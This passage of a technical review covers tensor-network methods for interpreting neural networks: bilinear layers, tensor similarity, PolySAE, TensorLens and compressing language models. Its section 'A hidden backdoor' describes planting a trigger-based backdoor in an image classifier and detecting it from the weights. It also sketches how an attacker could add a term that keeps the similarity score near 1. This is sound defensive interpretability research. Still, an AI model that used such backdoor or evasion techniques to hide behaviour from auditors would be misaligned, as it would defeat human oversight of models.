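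Even here, a few features don't explain every decision, and the strongest one alone can indicate the wrong digit. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest single contribution came from a feature for 9, but many smaller negative terms lowered the score for 9 just enough for the network to choose 3.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a reason to simplify a network before trying to explain it. They look for the shortest description that is still faithful to the network. In their example, a small classifier of animals and colours, cutting one unnecessary connection shortens the description from 1,824 to 1,744 bits. They caution that the parts of a shorter description can be harder for a person to understand. In the street-number network, ODT made the first two layers sparse but left the third fairly dense.

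### Accuracy compared with a ReLU network

The abstract of the χ-net paper describes the networks' accuracy as equal to that of their ordinary counterparts. The paper's own table, in per cent, shows a small but consistent gap:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| ReLU network | 85.7 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

The χ-nets trail by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth. The CompInterp tutorial acknowledges that these networks do worse when data are scarce, because they stop improving sooner when trained repeatedly on the same examples.

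The table also supports the finding about linear early layers. A χ-net with one layer is only 1.6 points less accurate than one with three, so the two extra layers contribute little on this task. A purely linear model reaches 23 per cent accuracy, so one round of multiplication accounts for most of the improvement over it. ODT has therefore found simple structure in a network that perhaps didn't need its depth, and a task that requires several rounds of multiplication would be a harder test.

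### A similarity score computed from weights

The Gram matrices can also compare two different networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define tensor similarity as the cosine similarity between the networks' complete tensors,

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. To avoid writing out the tensors, they pass a matrix of inner products from layer to layer, using the weights of both networks at each step.

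The usual alternatives are to compare raw weights or outputs. Comparing raw weights is unreliable because the numbering and scaling of neurons are arbitrary. Comparing outputs avoids this problem but covers only the inputs tested.

Different tensors can define the same polynomial, just as different interaction matrices can, and symmetrizing removes the ambiguity in both cases. A tensor with n input indices is symmetrized by averaging it over all orderings of those indices. Each polynomial then corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor, a result known as polarization. Two tensors have a cosine of 1 exactly when they are positive multiples of each other, so two networks score 1 exactly when they compute the same function up to a positive scale factor.

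### Two layers compared by hand

For layers with one output, write each neuron as u(w·x)(v·x). The symmetrized inner product of two layers is

⟨A, B⟩ = ½ Σ u u′ [ (w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′) ],

summed over every neuron of the first layer and every neuron of the second, with primes marking the second. Consider two layers with one neuron each:

| | w | v | u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | x₁x₂ |
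| Second layer | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | ½ | x₁x₂ |

The weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 when flattened into lists. Before symmetrizing, one interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the other has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their similarity is 0.

For the symmetrized score, w·w′ and v·v′ are both 0, while w·v′ = 1 and v·w′ = 2. The inner product is therefore ½ × ½ × (0 + 2) = ½. Each layer's inner product with itself is also ½, so the similarity is ½ divided by ½, or 1.

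The two layers don't need the same number of neurons. A third layer could compute x₁x₂ with two neurons, as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Its inner product with the first layer is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and the similarity is again 1.

### The Gaussian metric

When two networks are not equivalent, the score depends on how one weights their differences. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a weighting that matches the average behaviour on random inputs whose coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B,

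E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 Σ A_ij B_ij + tr(A) tr(B),

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Polynomials of higher degree have more terms of the second kind, in which indices of the same tensor pair up with each other. The weights alone therefore give the exact average over all Gaussian inputs, with no sampling.

The extra term can change the similarity. The functions x₁² and x₂² have no matrix entry in common, so their plain symmetrized similarity is 0, but neither is ever negative, and their similarity under the Gaussian metric is ⅓. The paper calls the Gaussian metric the stricter of the two, but both equal 1 in exactly the same cases and differ only for networks that are not equivalent.

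### Deeper networks

The guarantee is weaker for stacks of layers. Averaging over all orders of the eight inputs in a three-layer tree would involve 40,320 permutations and destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation efficient. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead symmetrize each layer separately, which covers only 128 of these permutations.

This can miss that two networks compute the same function. Suppose two networks have the same first layer, which computes x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². In the second layer, one network multiplies x₁² by x₂² and the other squares x₁x₂, so both output x₁²x₂² for every input. But each branch of the first network's tree contains two copies of the same variable, while each branch of the second's contains one x₁ and one x₂. Even with each layer symmetrized, the two tensors have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their similarity is 0.

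Two deep networks with a score of 1 still compute the same function up to scale, but two with a low score may do so too. The exact link with Gaussian inputs also no longer holds, since these two networks agree on every input.

### Forgetting and grokking

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used networks with a single bilinear layer, where the full guarantee applies, in three of their four main experiments. They first trained one on the street-number digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. Next they continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9 so that the network would forget it, and finally restored it.

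Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with a 9 from those without. In just the part of the tensor that gives the score for 9, the network that had forgotten the digit resembled the networks never trained on it and had almost no similarity to those that could recognize it. Raw-weight similarity and a standard comparison of outputs both gave much weaker patterns.

They repeated the test with a reference from a second network. They trained this network from different random weights, first without the 9 and then with it, and subtracted one tensor from the other to isolate what had changed. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when it forgot the 9 and recovered when the digit returned. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints from one run, because the neurons of two independently trained networks have no natural correspondence.

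In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples long before it begins to answer new ones correctly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues studied this in a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, a task that networks often solve with waves of particular frequencies. Tensor similarity divided training into three periods: the initial weights, memorization and the final solution. The network kept changing after its accuracy on new examples had reached 100 per cent, and the frequencies settled only near the end. The ordinary loss also reached its minimum only then, so it too would have shown that learning was incomplete. Tensor similarity can also compare the network at any two moments, but only the frequencies showed what it was learning.

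### A hidden backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a network's behaviour when a trigger appears. The researchers added a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10 per cent of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The network then classified 96 per cent of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81 per cent.

To measure how clearly each method separated the checkpoints before and after this training, they took the average similarity within each period and subtracted the average similarity between the periods:

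| Comparison | Split score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity showed the change without any images, whereas comparing outputs worked well only if the auditor already knew the trigger. An auditor who didn't know which digit was affected could compute all ten class scores and look for the largest change.

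The test was easier than a real audit in other ways. It required a copy of the network from before the attack, which an auditor may not have. Harmless further training would also change the weights, so an auditor would need to know what split score such training produces to judge whether 0.24 is suspicious.

A high similarity doesn't rule out a backdoor either, unless the score is exactly 1. Suppose an attacker adds a term λ(v·x)² to a network, where v has length one, λ is a tenth of the size of the network's tensor and the new term doesn't overlap with the old ones. The plain symmetrized similarity is still about 0.995, but the attacker can make the added term as large as they like by using an image that strongly matches v.

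### A two-layer language model

The fourth experiment used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Its attention replaces the softmax with the product of two sets of query–key scores, so each layer is a polynomial of degree 5. The model has about 2.9 million weights, nearly three quarters of which convert between tokens and vectors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, and saved 101 checkpoints at logarithmically spaced steps.

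Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. A separate test of how well the model predicted common short token sequences also showed continuing change through most of training, which suggests that the later periods are real.

One of the measures that showed little sign of the transitions was the similarity of the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. If tensor similarity were exactly the average over such inputs, the two measures should have agreed. The layer-by-layer symmetrizing may explain the difference, because the score can then change when the layers group their inputs differently, even if the function stays the same. Sampling error and the model's normalization could also contribute. Until these causes are separated, the transitions could reflect changes in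 what the model computes, how it computes it, or both.

The model in this experiment is tiny by current standards, although the paper describes the experiment as scaling to language models. Tarasov and colleagues note that, apart from tokenization, interpretability is the least developed use of tensor methods for language models.

### Are Gaussian inputs the right yardstick?

Gaussian inputs vary equally in every direction of the input space, but real data don't. In the addition task, for example, each number is a list of 113 entries with a single 1. The 226 entries of the two numbers form 25,651 distinct pairs, including each entry paired with itself. Of these, 12,656 pair two different entries of the same number, which can never both be 1. Nearly half of the coefficients therefore have no effect on the output for any valid input, but they still count towards the similarity score.

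Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters with small networks that find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions, including several that are far from Gaussian. It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10, because many of the weights then did not affect the answer. Real images and text probably resemble this exception, since many combinations of pixels or words never occur. Four inputs are too few to show how large the effect would be for such data.

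The argument for Gaussian inputs is that some of the most important behaviour lies outside the usual data. A comparison on ordinary street numbers would have missed the black diamond. An auditor looking for hidden rules may therefore want to give unusual inputs some weight, while someone checking whether two models give similar answers to real questions would not. The definition allows other weightings, and the calculation could start from the covariance of real data instead of an identity matrix. The score would then depend on a dataset again, but only through the correlations between pairs of inputs.

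### Detecting a change and explaining it

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they have more evidence that their method detects changes than that it identifies the components causing them. Restricting the score to one output narrows the search, but a researcher still has to work out what the network has learned. They suggest comparing individual paths through a network as a next step.

A score of 1 also doesn't show that two networks work in the same way, even though the paper presents the method as a test of internal logic. The layer that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and the one that subtracts two squares have a similarity of 1, although their intermediate steps differ. Gauderis and colleagues criticize explanations based only on a network's outputs because these can't distinguish two mechanisms that implement the same function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*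 (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses mechanism more directly by estimating from internal representations whether two models have equivalent interpretations. Its method applies to transformer-based models.

Both ODT and tensor similarity require networks built only from multiplication and addition, which excludes most current models. The autoencoders in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* avoid this restriction because they need only a model's activations, here those of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model. But they don't explain the layers that produced those activations. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multilinear networks would be useful for testing interpretability methods even if they never matched standard networks.

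## Bilinear language models and the cost of exact analysis at scale

To use ODT and tensor similarity on models like those in general use, developers would have to train bilinear versions that perform about as well. The exact calculations would have to remain feasible, and their results readable, for much larger models. Researchers can also use tensors to describe a trained model's activations without changing the model.

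### How well bilinear models perform

A bilinear layer is a small change to a current design. Many language models use SwiGLU layers, which compute

(Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx), with swish(v) = v / (1 + e^(−v)).

Removing the swish function leaves a bilinear layer. In 2020 Noam Shazeer compared several such layers by training language models to fill in missing text. Pearce and colleagues report that Shazeer's bilinear layers performed better than ordinary rectifier layers and almost as well as SwiGLU. In their own tests, bilinear layers reached the same loss for the same training time and a marginally higher loss for the same amount of data.

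A fully bilinear transformer also needs bilinear attention in place of softmax attention. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models with about 500 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The models covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs counted the batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU layers with bilinear ones made almost no difference, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4 per cent more batches.

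The true penalty could be larger or smaller. Each combination was run only once, and bilinear attention added about 10 per cent more weights. The comparison also assumes that every training step takes the same time, although softmax attention ran faster because it had specially optimized code. In earlier runs with models about the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training code had been tuned for softmax attention at that size, and puts the overall effect of bilinear attention somewhere between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. We can't extrapolate from such different results at only two sizes to models hundreds of times larger.

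### Bilinear attention

Bilinear attention multiplies two scores for each pair of positions, from two separate sets of queries and keys:

output at i = Σ_j (q_i · k_j)(q′_i · k′_j) v_j.

In bilinear attention, the two queries, two keys and one value are each linear in the input, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. Each attention weight is the product of two scores. Unlike softmax weights, these weights needn't be positive or add up to 1. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and −1 into weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. In bilinear attention, if the second scores are all 1, the weights are 2, 1 and −1, so the last token's value is subtracted from the weighted sum of the others.

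Bilinear attention also allows a shortcut for long texts. We can rearrange the sum as

(q_i ⊗ q′_i) · Σ_j (k_j ⊗ k′_j) ⊗ v_j,

where the sum over j is a running total that the model updates with each new token. For a head with vectors of length d, this takes a number of steps proportional to Ld³ for L tokens, instead of L²d. The shortcut therefore saves work when L is greater than d². With d = 128, the threshold is 16,384 tokens. (Riggs gives it as 1,600, apparently a slip, since the same calculation has 1.6 × 10⁴ a line earlier.) At a million tokens, it needs about 60 times fewer steps.

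The disadvantage is that the running total has a fixed size of d³, or about 2.1 million numbers per head. All the information a head carries from earlier text has to fit into it, however one computes the sum. A bilinear transformer therefore fails the L²M condition on long enough text, as a state-space model does, but the limit is probably far off in practice. A model with 18 layers of nine heads, like one that Riggs released, could hold about 340 million numbers, nearly 600 times as many as the smallest Mamba model in the earlier comparison.

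### Softmax, gates and normalization

Softmax, SwiGLU gates and normalization all prevent an exact polynomial description. Softmax divides one exponential by a sum of others, and the swish function in SwiGLU also contains an exponential. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that such functions are most problematic when analyzing mechanisms that span several layers, because one can't multiply the layers' weights together.

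Normalization is less of an obstacle. Most transformers divide each vector by its length, up to a constant, before passing it to a layer, and then add the layer's output to the original vector. For a bilinear layer B, this gives

x + B(x/|x|) = x + B(x)/|x|².

The division rescales the whole layer but doesn't change the relative strength of the interactions inside it, so the eigenvectors of each interaction matrix are still valid. But the factor 1/|x|² is not a polynomial, and it affects every later layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their small language model by normalizing only once, just before the final scores, with a single number calculated from the first token. Riggs's models also normalize queries and keys, so even they are not exact tensor networks.

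A commenter on Riggs's post suggested changing the arithmetic instead of the network. If "addition" means taking the larger of two numbers and "multiplication" means ordinary addition, then max(0, x) becomes a sum, and one can still contract tensors. Riggs replied that this would allow more of the standard functions but would probably make the networks harder to interpret, because current methods rely on ordinary linear algebra, such as cosine similarity.

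### Converting a trained model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so Pearce and colleagues tested in their 2024 paper whether they could convert an existing one. They chose TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its SwiGLU layers use the function v / (1 + e^(−βv)) with β = 1. Setting β to 0 turns this into v/2, which makes the layer bilinear. The team reached the same loss whether they set β to 0 at once or lowered it gradually during fine-tuning.

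| Model | Fine-tuning on FineWeb | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear model's final loss was 0.06 higher than that of the original model fine-tuned on FineWeb, which means about 6 per cent higher perplexity. It was lower than the original's loss without fine-tuning, but only because the original had never been trained on FineWeb. The bilinear model's loss was still falling after 500 million tokens, while the fine-tuned original had stopped improving after 105 million. The conversion used a single graphics processor and less than 0.02 per cent as many tokens as the original training.

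This is encouraging evidence that conversion takes little compute, but the converted model is only partly bilinear because its attention layers kept their softmax. Pearce and colleagues also warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways. An explanation of the converted model may therefore not apply to the original, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

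### Arithmetic, memory and readability

Suppose someone trained a network with 32 bilinear layers and a width of 4,096. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a modest model by current standards. If we ignore attention for the moment, the main quantities are:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Steps for ODT in one layer, about h⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Steps for ODT in all 32 layers | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
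| Entries in one layer's full tensor, h³ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Degree of the whole polynomial, 2³² | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| First-layer eigenvectors behind one output, h³² | about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ |

A data-centre processor running at a modest 10¹³ operations a second would take 15 minutes to complete 9.0 × 10¹⁵ steps. The true time would be several times longer, because the h⁴ estimate leaves out constant factors, but it would still be tiny compared with training time.

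Memory is a tighter limit, because one full tensor takes about 275 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. That is more than most single processors hold, although one can divide the tensor among several processors and treat the layers one at a time. Tensor similarity avoids the problem, because Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' algorithm for bilinear layers needs only a few matrix multiplications per layer. If the hidden dimension equals the width, this takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps per layer, roughly 500 times fewer than ODT.

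The number of terms is a much more serious obstacle. In their 2024 paper, Pearce and colleagues decomposed a deep network by finding the eigenvectors for an output, treating each one as an output of the layer below, and repeating. They could still read the result for a two-layer digit classifier. Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive eigenvalue led to first-layer patterns with sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative one led to vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the network uses the vague shapes to reject other digits that look like a 6.

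With 32 layers, the same method gives the last number in the table. Keeping only two eigenvectors at each step would still leave more than 4 billion (2³²) patterns for a single output. Attention makes this worse, because a block with one bilinear attention layer and one bilinear MLP layer has degree 10, so 32 blocks have degree 10³². Pearce and colleagues say that the method probably won't scale without improvements. Another reader of Riggs's post pointed out that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had done similar but unpublished experiments in 2022. Riggs understood these as attempts to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders, and thought the same approach would fail for bilinear transformers because the number of terms grows exponentially.

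The first limit reached is therefore the number of terms a person can read. ODT reduces this number because all the branches at one level of the tree share the same directions. If k directions are enough at every bond, each layer has k outputs and k(k + 1)/2 pairs of inputs. For k = 14, about the number found in the street-number classifier without its constant input, this gives 1,470 coefficients per layer and 47,040 in all, which a patient team could study. For k = 1,000, it gives about 500 million per layer. Language models probably need many more directions than a digit classifier because they have to distinguish far more things. Measuring k in a bilinear language model of even moderate size would be more informative than another estimate of computing time.

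### Quadratic features for ordinary models

Another approach is to analyze the activations of models already in use. Dooms and Gauderis do this with bilinear autoencoders, whose features have the form (l·x)(r·x), where x is an activation vector and l and r are learned directions. A single feature responds strongly within a cone-shaped region, and a sum of features can describe a curved shape. For example, x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle, whereas an ordinary SAE might need a separate feature for each part of the circle.

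The autoencoder reconstructs all the products x_i x_j instead of x itself. At a width of 4,096 there are nearly 17 million of them for each token, but training doesn't require writing them out. If f is the list of feature activations, the squared error is

fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + (x·x)²,

where each entry of K is (l_a·l_b)(r_a·r_b) for a pair of features a and b. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of features, and the memory only in proportion to it.

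Dooms and Gauderis illustrate the method with groups of features they found from the autoencoder's weights. In one group, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle, and in another, different senses of "new" form a triangle. These shapes would be hard to find by looking for single directions, but pictures of selected examples don't show that the language model uses them. The basic version also can't distinguish an activation from its opposite, because the products x_i x_j are the same for x and −x.

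### Products of features in a sparse autoencoder

In an ordinary SAE, a feature always contributes the same direction to the reconstruction, whatever other features are active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but add products of two and three features to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂ B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z),

where z is the list of feature activations. Features for "star" and "coffee" can then jointly contribute a direction for "Starbucks" that neither contributes alone.

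For GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 features and a width of 768, B alone would have about 2 × 10¹¹ entries. Koromilas and colleagues avoid this by projecting the features into a shared space of about 64 dimensions, multiplying them there and mapping the result back. This low-rank tensor adds only about 3 per cent to the size of the SAE.

They tested the features by using them to classify texts, for example by language or topic, and measured success with the F1 score, for which 100 is perfect. Using only the single best feature for each label, PolySAE scored about 8 points higher on average than ordinary SAEs, with similar reconstruction error. The average hides large differences between models, however. The table shows PolySAE's advantage in points, averaged over three kinds of SAE:

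| Model | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The advantage is smallest in the largest model, where it almost disappears when the classifier can use five features. The models also come from different families, so size may not be the reason, but the trend gives little reason to expect large gains at larger scales.

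The evidence that the products represent meaningful combinations is mixed. Koromilas and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the strength of an interaction and how often its two features occur together. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the decoder just records common pairs, but random interaction strengths would also have a correlation near zero. In a more useful test, they had a language model rate 70,000 interactions for how well each matched the combined meaning of its two features, and about 12 per cent scored above 0.9. Rating randomly chosen pairs the same way would show how far that is above chance.

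They also tried to steer GPT-2 Small by adding feature directions to its activations. Adding the directions for "canada" and "oil", for instance, made it complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Across 324 combinations of prompt and concept, the intended word moved up the model's ranking in 71 per cent of cases and down in only three. PolySAE's directions worked better than those of an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts.

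This intervention doesn't test the products, because the steering vector was the sum of two ordinary feature directions and didn't use the quadratic term B. The result suggests that training with products improves the single features. To test an interaction, one would add the direction that B assigns to the pair and compare its effect with that of the two single directions.

### One tensor for each input

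Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, describe a whole transformer, with its softmax, gates and normalization, as a single tensor. To do so they give up having one tensor for all inputs. They run the model on a particular text and then treat the attention weights, the normalization factors and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input as fixed numbers. Every remaining step is linear, so multiplying the steps together gives a tensor T with

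output at position i = Σ_j T(i, j) x_j,

apart from constant terms, where T(i, j) is a matrix that acts on the vector of token j. This is the same ratio m(x) that Sharkey objected to in ordinary MLP layers, since one can find it only by running the model.

The description is exact for the chosen text, but others are possible. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals 6 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. If we fix x₁, the function is 3x₂ and the whole output seems to come from x₂, but if we fix x₂, the function is 2x₁ and the whole output seems to come from x₁. TensorLens always fixes the attention weights, so it credits a token for the value it passes on but not for attracting attention. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of these steps for simplicity.

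They also prove a bound on the error when the input changes slightly, but the bound is weak. It is the size of the change in the model's output plus a positive term, so assuming that the output doesn't change would give a smaller guaranteed error.

The experiments are more persuasive. Atad and colleagues reduced each T(i, j) to a single score, hid the highest-scoring tokens or image patches first, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. In the image model DeiT-Base, the best version of TensorLens scored 0.82, while all eight methods based on combining attention matrices scored below 0.6. In BERT, a language model that processes text in both directions, TensorLens scored 0.158 and the attention-based methods scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that predict the next token, the type behind most chatbots, although TensorLens always came first or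 second.

In another test, they averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, and applied the average to new words. For most relations, the averaged tensor reproduced Pythia-1B's answers more often than an earlier linear method did. For some relations, both methods did little better than guessing.

Memory is the main practical limit. With 128 tokens and a width of 2,048, T has 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries, exactly as many as the full tensor of a bilinear layer of width 4,096. But T describes only one text, and its size grows with the square of the text's length. The experiments stopped at models with about a billion weights.

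Tarasov and colleagues count only three substantive uses of tensors for interpreting language models: bilinear MLPs, PolySAE and TensorLens. They add that these methods analyze such different objects that a comparison table would make little sense.

### Would developers change their models?

Developers would also need a reason to train bilinear models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that developers will have no incentive to adopt such models at scale if they can't match standard ones. Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy them as leading general models if they were, say, 50 per cent less efficient.

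Riggs replies that some uses need reliability more than general ability. A self-driving car can't fail often, but a model that writes mathematical proofs can, because a checker catches its mistakes. Companies might therefore pay for smaller bilinear models, each trained for one task, if researchers could show exactly how those models work. This argument assumes that interpretability will succeed, which Riggs calls debatable but thinks likely. Riggs also expects that optimizing a model for interpretability would further reduce its abilities, a loss that the 4 per cent figure doesn't include.

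A reader asked whether it would be better to find out first how performance changes with model size. Riggs prioritized interpreting the models, since only about four or five people were working on them full time. That order seems right. The architecture's measured penalty is already small enough for a company to accept if the benefit were large, but nobody has yet used exact analysis to make a bilinear language model measurably more reliable.

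Even without commercial adoption, bilinear models could serve as the test beds that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have in mind. For example, researchers could train a PolySAE on a bilinear model's activations and check whether the products it finds correspond to products in the model's weights. If they didn't, there would be little reason to trust the method on an ordinary model. Even if they did, the method would still need testing on softmax attention and SwiGLU gates, where there is no exact answer to compare against.

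## Compressing language models with tensor networks

Engineers can compress a trained language model by replacing each of its weight matrices with a chain of small tensors, usually to save memory. In *CompactifAI*, Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024) also describe this kind of compression as more interpretable than the alternatives. Their company, Multiverse Computing, later claimed to have used it to find and remove political censorship in a large model.

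### From a matrix to a chain

Tomut and colleagues illustrate the method with a 216 × 216 matrix, which has 46,656 weights. Since 216 = 6 × 6 × 6, three digits from 0 to 5 label each row and three more label each column. The chain has three tensors, and each takes one row digit and the matching column digit. Physicists call it a matrix product operator. One builds it as follows:

1. Regroup the weights into a table with 36 rows, one for each combination of the first row digit and first column digit. The other four digits label its 1,296 columns.
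2. Compute the SVD and keep only the χ largest singular values. The vectors on the row side become the first small tensor.
3. Regroup what remains and repeat, to separate the second pair of digits from the third.

The chain has 72χ + 36χ² entries. An exact copy can require χ = 36, which gives 49,248 entries, more than the original matrix has. With χ = 10, the chain has 4,320 entries, less than a tenth as many as the original.

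The entropy profiles of fine-tuning updates came from a chain with all the row digits before the column digits. Pairing each row digit with its matching column digit changes which matrices need only a small bond dimension, just as keeping matched bits adjacent did in the earlier four-bit example. With this pairing, the identity matrix has full rank, 216, but a bond dimension of only 1, while a column times a row has rank 1 but can need the maximum bond dimension, 36. Truncating a chain is therefore a different approximation from ordinary low-rank truncation, and neither is always better.

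Tarasov and colleagues consider a Llama-3-8B matrix with 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or 58.7 million weights. A chain of four tensors with every bond dimension set to 64 has about 991,000 entries, roughly 60 times fewer. They give these figures for a model trained in this form, but truncating an existing matrix to these bond dimensions gives the same count. The two outer bond dimensions cannot exceed 64, so only the middle bond is truncated, and an exact copy could need a dimension of 7,168 there.

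Like the entropy profiles, the result depends on the arbitrary numbering of the rows and columns. Tarasov and colleagues describe a related method, TQCompressor, that reorders the rows and columns before compressing to reach a higher compression ratio at the same benchmark quality.

### Why compressed models need retraining

Truncation by SVD keeps the error in the weights small, but the error in the outputs may still be large. In the earlier table with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), dropping the smaller singular value loses only 10 per cent of the sum of squared entries. But if this table is a layer's weight matrix and the layer's typical input is (0.1, 1), truncation changes the output from (0.3, 1) to (0.3, 0), which loses 92 per cent of the output's sum of squares.

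Tomut and colleagues add that truncating one layer at a time ignores the effect of the others, a weakness that ODT avoids in χ-nets. They therefore retrain the compressed model briefly, which they call healing. Tarasov and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zagitov and others in which a light repair recovered only part of the lost quality, and conclude that healing is more than a cosmetic correction. Healing makes it harder to learn about the original network, because the healed model's behaviour depends on the retraining data as well as on what truncation kept.

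### CompactifAI on LLaMA-2

Tomut and colleagues compressed Meta's LLaMA-2 from 7 billion weights to 2.1 billion and healed it with less than one pass through some general chat datasets. They compared the result with quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Scores are percentages:

| | Original | 4-bit | Chains | Chains, with other layers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
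| Size in gigabytes | 27.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.4 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 23.1 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 17.7 |

Quantization alone gave a smaller model than the chains alone, and that model scored higher on four of the five tests. Combining the two gave the smallest model, and Tomut and colleagues put its loss of accuracy at 2 to 3 per cent. On arithmetic, however, it lost 5.3 points, almost a quarter of the original score. That is much more than the sum of the separate losses, which were 0.6 points with quantization and 0.5 with the chains.

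### Which layers tolerate truncation

To decide where to compress, Tomut and colleagues truncated individual layers in four of the model's 32 blocks and measured the MMLU score. Layers in the first blocks were sensitive to truncation, and the researchers advise against compressing them to less than half their size. From the middle of the network onwards, layers could shrink to 10 per cent of their size without significantly lowering the score. The exception was the last MLP matrix in each block, which they recommend not compressing.

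If truncating a layer barely changes the test score, the correlations that the discarded terms carried across that cut made little difference to the score. Truncation tests this by intervening on the trained network, which most entropy measurements don't do. However, it doesn't reveal what the layer computes. For example, the identity matrix copies its input and a matrix with every entry equal to 1/216 averages all the inputs, but the two compress equally well.

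A layer may also tolerate truncation because the test doesn't use what the layer does, or because another layer does the same job. If two layers carry the same information, truncating either one alone does no harm but truncating both does, so a survey that truncates one layer at a time would wrongly mark both as unimportant. Truncation might also remove something harmful. *A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called TensorLLM compressed attention weights by up to about 250 times and improved results on reasoning benchmarks.

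The map of sensitive layers also doesn't seem to depend on tensor networks. Tomut and colleagues note that it agrees with earlier work by Gromov and others on how little the deeper layers contribute to performance. They describe their map as more refined because it distinguishes the matrices within a block, but truncating each matrix with an ordinary SVD would give the same level of detail. One could test whether the chain adds something by comparing its map with the SVD map at equal numbers of parameters and looking for layers where they disagree.

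### Chains compared with plain low rank

Tarasov and colleagues compared the formats directly, though in models trained from scratch and not in compressed ones. They replaced the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with several kinds of factorization and trained each version on 2.5 billion tokens. One kind was a sum of Kronecker products, which is a paired chain with only two tensors. Lower loss is better:

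| Format | Weights outside the embeddings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrices | 85 million | 3.345 |
| Sum of Kronecker products | 33–35 million | 3.559 |
| Plain low rank | 33–35 million | 3.621 |
| Chain with paired digits, as in CompactifAI | 33–35 million | 3.769 |
| Chain with row digits first | 33–35 million | 3.874 |

Both longer chains did worse than a plain low-rank matrix. Tarasov and colleagues used the same bond dimension everywhere and one training recipe for all the models, so better settings could change the ranking. Still, these results give no reason to expect a chain to match the structure of a language model's weights better than a low-rank matrix does.

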